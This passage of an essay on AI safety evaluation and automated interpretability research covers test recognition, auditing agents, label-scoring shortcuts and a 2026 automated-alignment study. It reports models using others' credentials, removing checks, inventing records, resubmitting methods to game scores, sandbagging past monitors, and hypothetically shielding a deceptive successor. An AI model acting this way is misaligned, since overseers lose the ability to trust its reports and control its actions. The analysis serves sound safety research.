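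The guarantee depends on the sample, though. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, the developer would have to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity to seize control of something, the developer may have no such conversation to examine until it is too late. OpenAI acknowledges that some failures are too rare to show up in routine use, or too serious to wait for.

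Deliberate tests can create these situations, but models may recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (reasoning about what a test is looking for) respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can exaggerate a risk as well as hide it. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

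OpenAI also has models continue real conversations from which it has removed identifying details, while another model simulates any tool responses. This makes the situations more realistic, but inconsistent tool responses can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI's auditing agents change a task, watch how the model responds, and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Anyone can understand these findings, which makes them persuasive in a way that Redwood Research thinks decoded thoughts are not.

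One reader of Nanda's essay argued that behavioural tests have a limit that more effort can't remove. If a safe model and a dangerous one give identical results in every test, developers will need some evidence from inside the models to tell them apart. The same reader granted that there would be nothing to worry about if both models behaved identically and safely on every possible input, so the concern is how they behave on inputs nobody tested.

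The value of combining behavioural and internal evidence depends on whether they miss the same deceptions. Suppose behavioural tests have already reduced the chance of deception from 10% to 5%. A clean result from the earlier method with half coverage would reduce it to 2.8% if the method still covered half of the deceptions that survive the tests. If it covered none of them, the chance would stay at 5%.

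Both kinds of evidence also go out of date. OpenAI warns that the evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A reader of Nanda's essay raised the harder case of agents that keep learning after release and slowly become different from the model an auditor examined. The reply was that interpretations should still hold unless the later training uses a sizeable fraction of the original computing power, and that a developer who can afford that can also afford to repeat the analysis regularly.

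## AI systems doing interpretability research

Repeating the whole analysis for every new model takes a great deal of labour, which AI systems could supply cheaply. Cammarata already relies on AI tools to describe neurons. Whether AI systems would improve coverage, and not only the usual measurements, depends on which of their results someone can check.

### Which results somebody can check

| Task | How to check the result | What a good result leaves open |
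|---|---|---|
| Training a better SAE | A program computes reconstruction error and sparsity | Whether the SAE has rare features |
| Labelling a neuron or feature | A second model predicts activations from the label | Rare cases, and what the neuron does to the output |
| Tracing a circuit | Researchers change parts of the model and compare the effects with predictions | Whether the model uses the same circuit on other prompts |
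| Finding a planted flaw | The people who planted it know the answer | Whether natural flaws are harder to find |
| Judging that nothing was missed | No direct check exists | Nearly everything |

An agent that trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gets a score as soon as training ends and can immediately try again. Testing whether an agent can find a flaw planted in a model gives an equally clear result, but somebody has to make a new flawed model for each fair test. Agents will probably improve fastest where feedback is quick, so SAEs and feature labels could get much better while it remains just as uncertain whether anything was missed.

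Automated alignment research could leave developers confident in a model that is not aligned, even if every agent is honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a programme in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. The agents might sabotage the research, or fail to find a solution and report that they failed. The paper sets both possibilities aside and argues that the research could still look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, because some of the important tasks are hard to supervise. An interpretability programme would fail in this way if it labelled every feature well but wrongly concluded that the model had no way to deceive anyone.

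### Scoring a label by what it predicts

Most automated labelling follows the method OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL in 2023, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises. GPT-4 first writes an explanation of a neuron from texts that show how strongly it fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between the actual activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

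score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

The sums run over all tokens, and the bars denote averages. Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score about 0. Two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, take less compute. In detection, a model reads the label and decides whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

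A label can score very well and still leave out what matters. If a neuron fires equally strongly on 100 mentions of Colorado and one mention of a tornado in 10,000 tokens, the label "Colorado" would miss only the tornado and score 0.995.

OpenAI acknowledged that its explanations described what a neuron's activity correlates with, not the mechanism behind it. The explanations also scored lower for larger models. OpenAI compared its correlation-based scoring with a more compute-intensive method, which changes the neuron's activity and measures the effect on the model's output, and found correlation a reasonable proxy. But a proxy that is good on average can still be wrong about a particular neuron, and SAE features from randomised models can also score well.

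The test data can also reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for studying features. The passages that activated a feature were usually 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features, without using the labels. The language models that read the labels achieved 0.838.

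Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. With less favourable assumptions about where some of them fell, the rule scored 0.880. A rule that only counted the marks did not depend on those assumptions and scored 0.969.

The language models don't seem to have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The labels also contain real information. On ordinary passages cut at random points, a commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activations when it saw the right labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. The existing scores therefore have some value, but a system trained to raise them might learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small scorer on the stored passages, and it lost 63% of its score on ordinary text. A copy trained without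 any labels reached 83% of the original's score on the stored passages.

Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did, on all four measures and both language models tested. For activation prediction on the smaller model, the choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten best features on one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Average scores looked stable, so a team that reported only averages would have missed these differences.

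### Agents that label neurons and explain circuits

Some agents now use the score to improve their own labels. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one agent drafts explanations of a neuron, and others split them into separate meanings and group similar ones. A final agent then rewrites each description for up to five rounds. In each round, it works from earlier versions and their scores, proposes eight new ones and keeps the best. This raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 across three language models.

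The system's design doesn't allow rewriting to add new meanings, so it can't recover any that the earlier agents overlook. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting raised the score from 0.453 to 0.508 while the number of meanings per neuron stayed at 5.05. For one neuron, the first draft listed strong firing in text about calculation, but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. Dropping it may have been right, but better scores for those six descriptions would not show whether it was. Liu and colleagues also studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which are the least likely to hold rare behaviour.

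Explaining a circuit takes more work than writing labels because the explanation includes claims about causes. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers that imitate short programs, so the correct explanation is known. The agents received the location of each circuit and had to explain its parts. In the researchers' system, an agent observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by changing the component's activity. The best agents chose the right role from five options 79% of the time and worked out what the whole circuit did 83% of the time. Their written descriptions of individual components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

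The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of the circuits without requiring any particular procedure, it ran a causal test on 15, relied on observation alone for 12, and guessed the answer from examples for the other four without loading the model. It still identified what the circuits did as often as the version that had to test its ideas, so a developer could not tell from the final answers alone which agent had tested them.

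Performance on the small transformers also poorly predicted performance on one natural circuit, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been the best at identifying what the small circuits did, explained only one of this circuit's ten components correctly. It got seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. Ten components are too few to rank the models, and newer models may do better at both tasks.

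Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with published ones. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, looked competitive with the human researchers. But Claude could reproduce the published account of the IOI circuit from memory, down to individual attention head numbers, and its analysis never mentioned recognising the task. Memory didn't fully explain the agent's performance, since it did much worse when the team replaced most of its experimental evidence with noise.

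The human answers weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a wider sample of text that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the published label would have lost marks for a reasonable answer.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On four of the five tasks, groupings that did well on this test also tended to agree with the experts' groupings. The test can check some claims at scale, but only about heads already placed in the circuit. The agents in both studies start from a circuit that researchers have located, so neither tests whether agents would notice a missing part.

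### The August 2026 study

The strongest evidence that AI systems can do safety research comes from outside interpretability. On 28 August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. They worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking and reward hacking.

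Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw how the trained model scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

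A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore count as 75%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these figures, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for two further tests usually reduced misbehaviour in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers also developed a total of 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers.

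The comparison favours the agents because the researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The team says it shouldn't be read as a direct contest. It does show how much a cheap agent can achieve by making many attempts at a clear target, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150.

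In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model reached 65% on the Petri alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten chosen failures.

### Whether success carries over to other failures

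The team has since renamed the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and fits the evidence better. The unseen benchmarks test whether a method learned on some measures of deception works on another, not whether it helps with a failure that nobody named.

There is some reason to hope that improvements would carry over to failures outside the list of ten. Methods tuned on several benchmarks generalised, while those tuned on only one didn't, so wider targets seem to produce more general improvements. An experiment could test this further by letting agents work on nine of the failures and measuring the tenth. But Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one failure can make another worse. Claude Sonnet 5 had to address all ten together for this reason, which would not have protected a failure outside the list.

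The ten were also chosen because researchers had studied them widely and could measure them. If a failure is new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for it, the agents have no test result to improve. The agents' success is therefore good evidence about problems that people can already specify, but weak evidence about the computation that interpretability researchers most fear missing.

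### What cheap labour could change

The case for automation is still strong, because some parts of models go unexamined only for lack of labour. Suppose an agent could inspect a feature in one minute. At $4 an hour, checking all 12 million or so live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE would cost about $800,000. At $150 an hour, the same work would cost $30 million. Agents could also address other weaknesses without needing new ideas, by testing labels on rare text, training several SAEs and comparing them, or tracing the same behaviour under thousands of wordings.

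A simple search still couldn't cover combinations of features. Those 12 million features form about 72 trillion pairs, and spending a minute on each would cost nearly $5 trillion. Agents would need a good theory of which combinations matter, and a mistake in that theory could lead them all to miss the same thing.

AI systems might find such a theory. Nanda, whose pessimism was mainly about research by humans, thinks highly reliable safeguards will probably require AI systems, as researchers or as monitors. He also expects that using AI systems to oversee other AI systems directly would be better than using them for interpretability.

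The main argument against relying on them is that the harder a system optimises a score, the less the score may say about its purpose. Part of the problem is luck. Suppose each label's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. If an agent writes many labels and keeps the winner, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

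If the two variances are equal, half the lead is luck. Some August agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Such resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 attempts that monitors flagged as cheating, out of 1,601 in total. One agent described resubmitting as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Luck is fairly easy to correct by scoring the winning label again on new text. But a shortcut such as the marked middle token will inflate the score every time the test has the same format, and an omission such as the tornado may never affect the score. Once most labels score close to 1, further optimisation can gain little from describing the neuron better and may mostly reward shortcuts, which would raise the score without improving coverage.

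A dishonest agent would make this worse. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude models could deliberately do poor work on machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors detecting it. An agent could protect a deceptive successor without falsifying anything, by labeling millions of features correctly and doing a slightly worse job on a few.

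### Keeping the score honest

Secretly planting flaws in models is the best available test of whether agents can find something they weren't told about. The flaws have to be new each time because agents may have read about old ones, as Claude had with the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Some of the models should have no flaw, to measure false alarms. If agents find all of 30 secret flaws, their miss rate on flaws made in the same way is below about 10% with 95% confidence. This result is useful for deliberately planted flaws but provides a much weaker guarantee for flaws that training produces by accident.

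Forecasts test understanding more directly. Before an experiment, an agent would have to predict how the model will behave on inputs chosen by someone else, or after a specified change to its activations. Chen and colleagues already make agents describe each method in writing before they see its results, which prevents them from inventing a rationale afterwards. Adding a numerical prediction would be a small step. Wrong forecasts would expose explanations that are plausible but bad, though correct ones would support an explanation only on the kinds of input tested.

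The same team suggests training a model on the failures of earlier generations of AI systems to forecast which failures will appear in the next. Agents could then work on some failures that no one has named yet. However, the model would learn only from failures that people discovered, and there have been few generations so far.

Independent replication by agents needs a different model as well as a different method, because two copies of the same model may miss the same things. Even a different model may not be fully independent. In Haklay and colleagues' study, the judge, GPT-5, had also memorized the IOI circuit.

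Replication could give a rough estimate of how many mechanisms both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one team finds 40 mechanisms, another finds 30, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, which leaves about 10. This assumes that a mechanism found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also can't include anything that neither method can detect.

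Agents should report what they failed to explain. If Khan and colleagues' system can't explain a component after three rounds, it stops and keeps its latest guess as a tentative explanation. Khan and colleagues also recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. Xupeng Chen wants every labelling score reported next to the best score a rule can get without reading the label. A large study could also list the neurons with no predictive label, the error nodes in its graphs and the causal tests it never ran. But if developers reward agents for keeping that list short, the agents will have a reason to count doubtful cases as explained. Someone else would need to recheck a random sample of the cases the agents count as explained.
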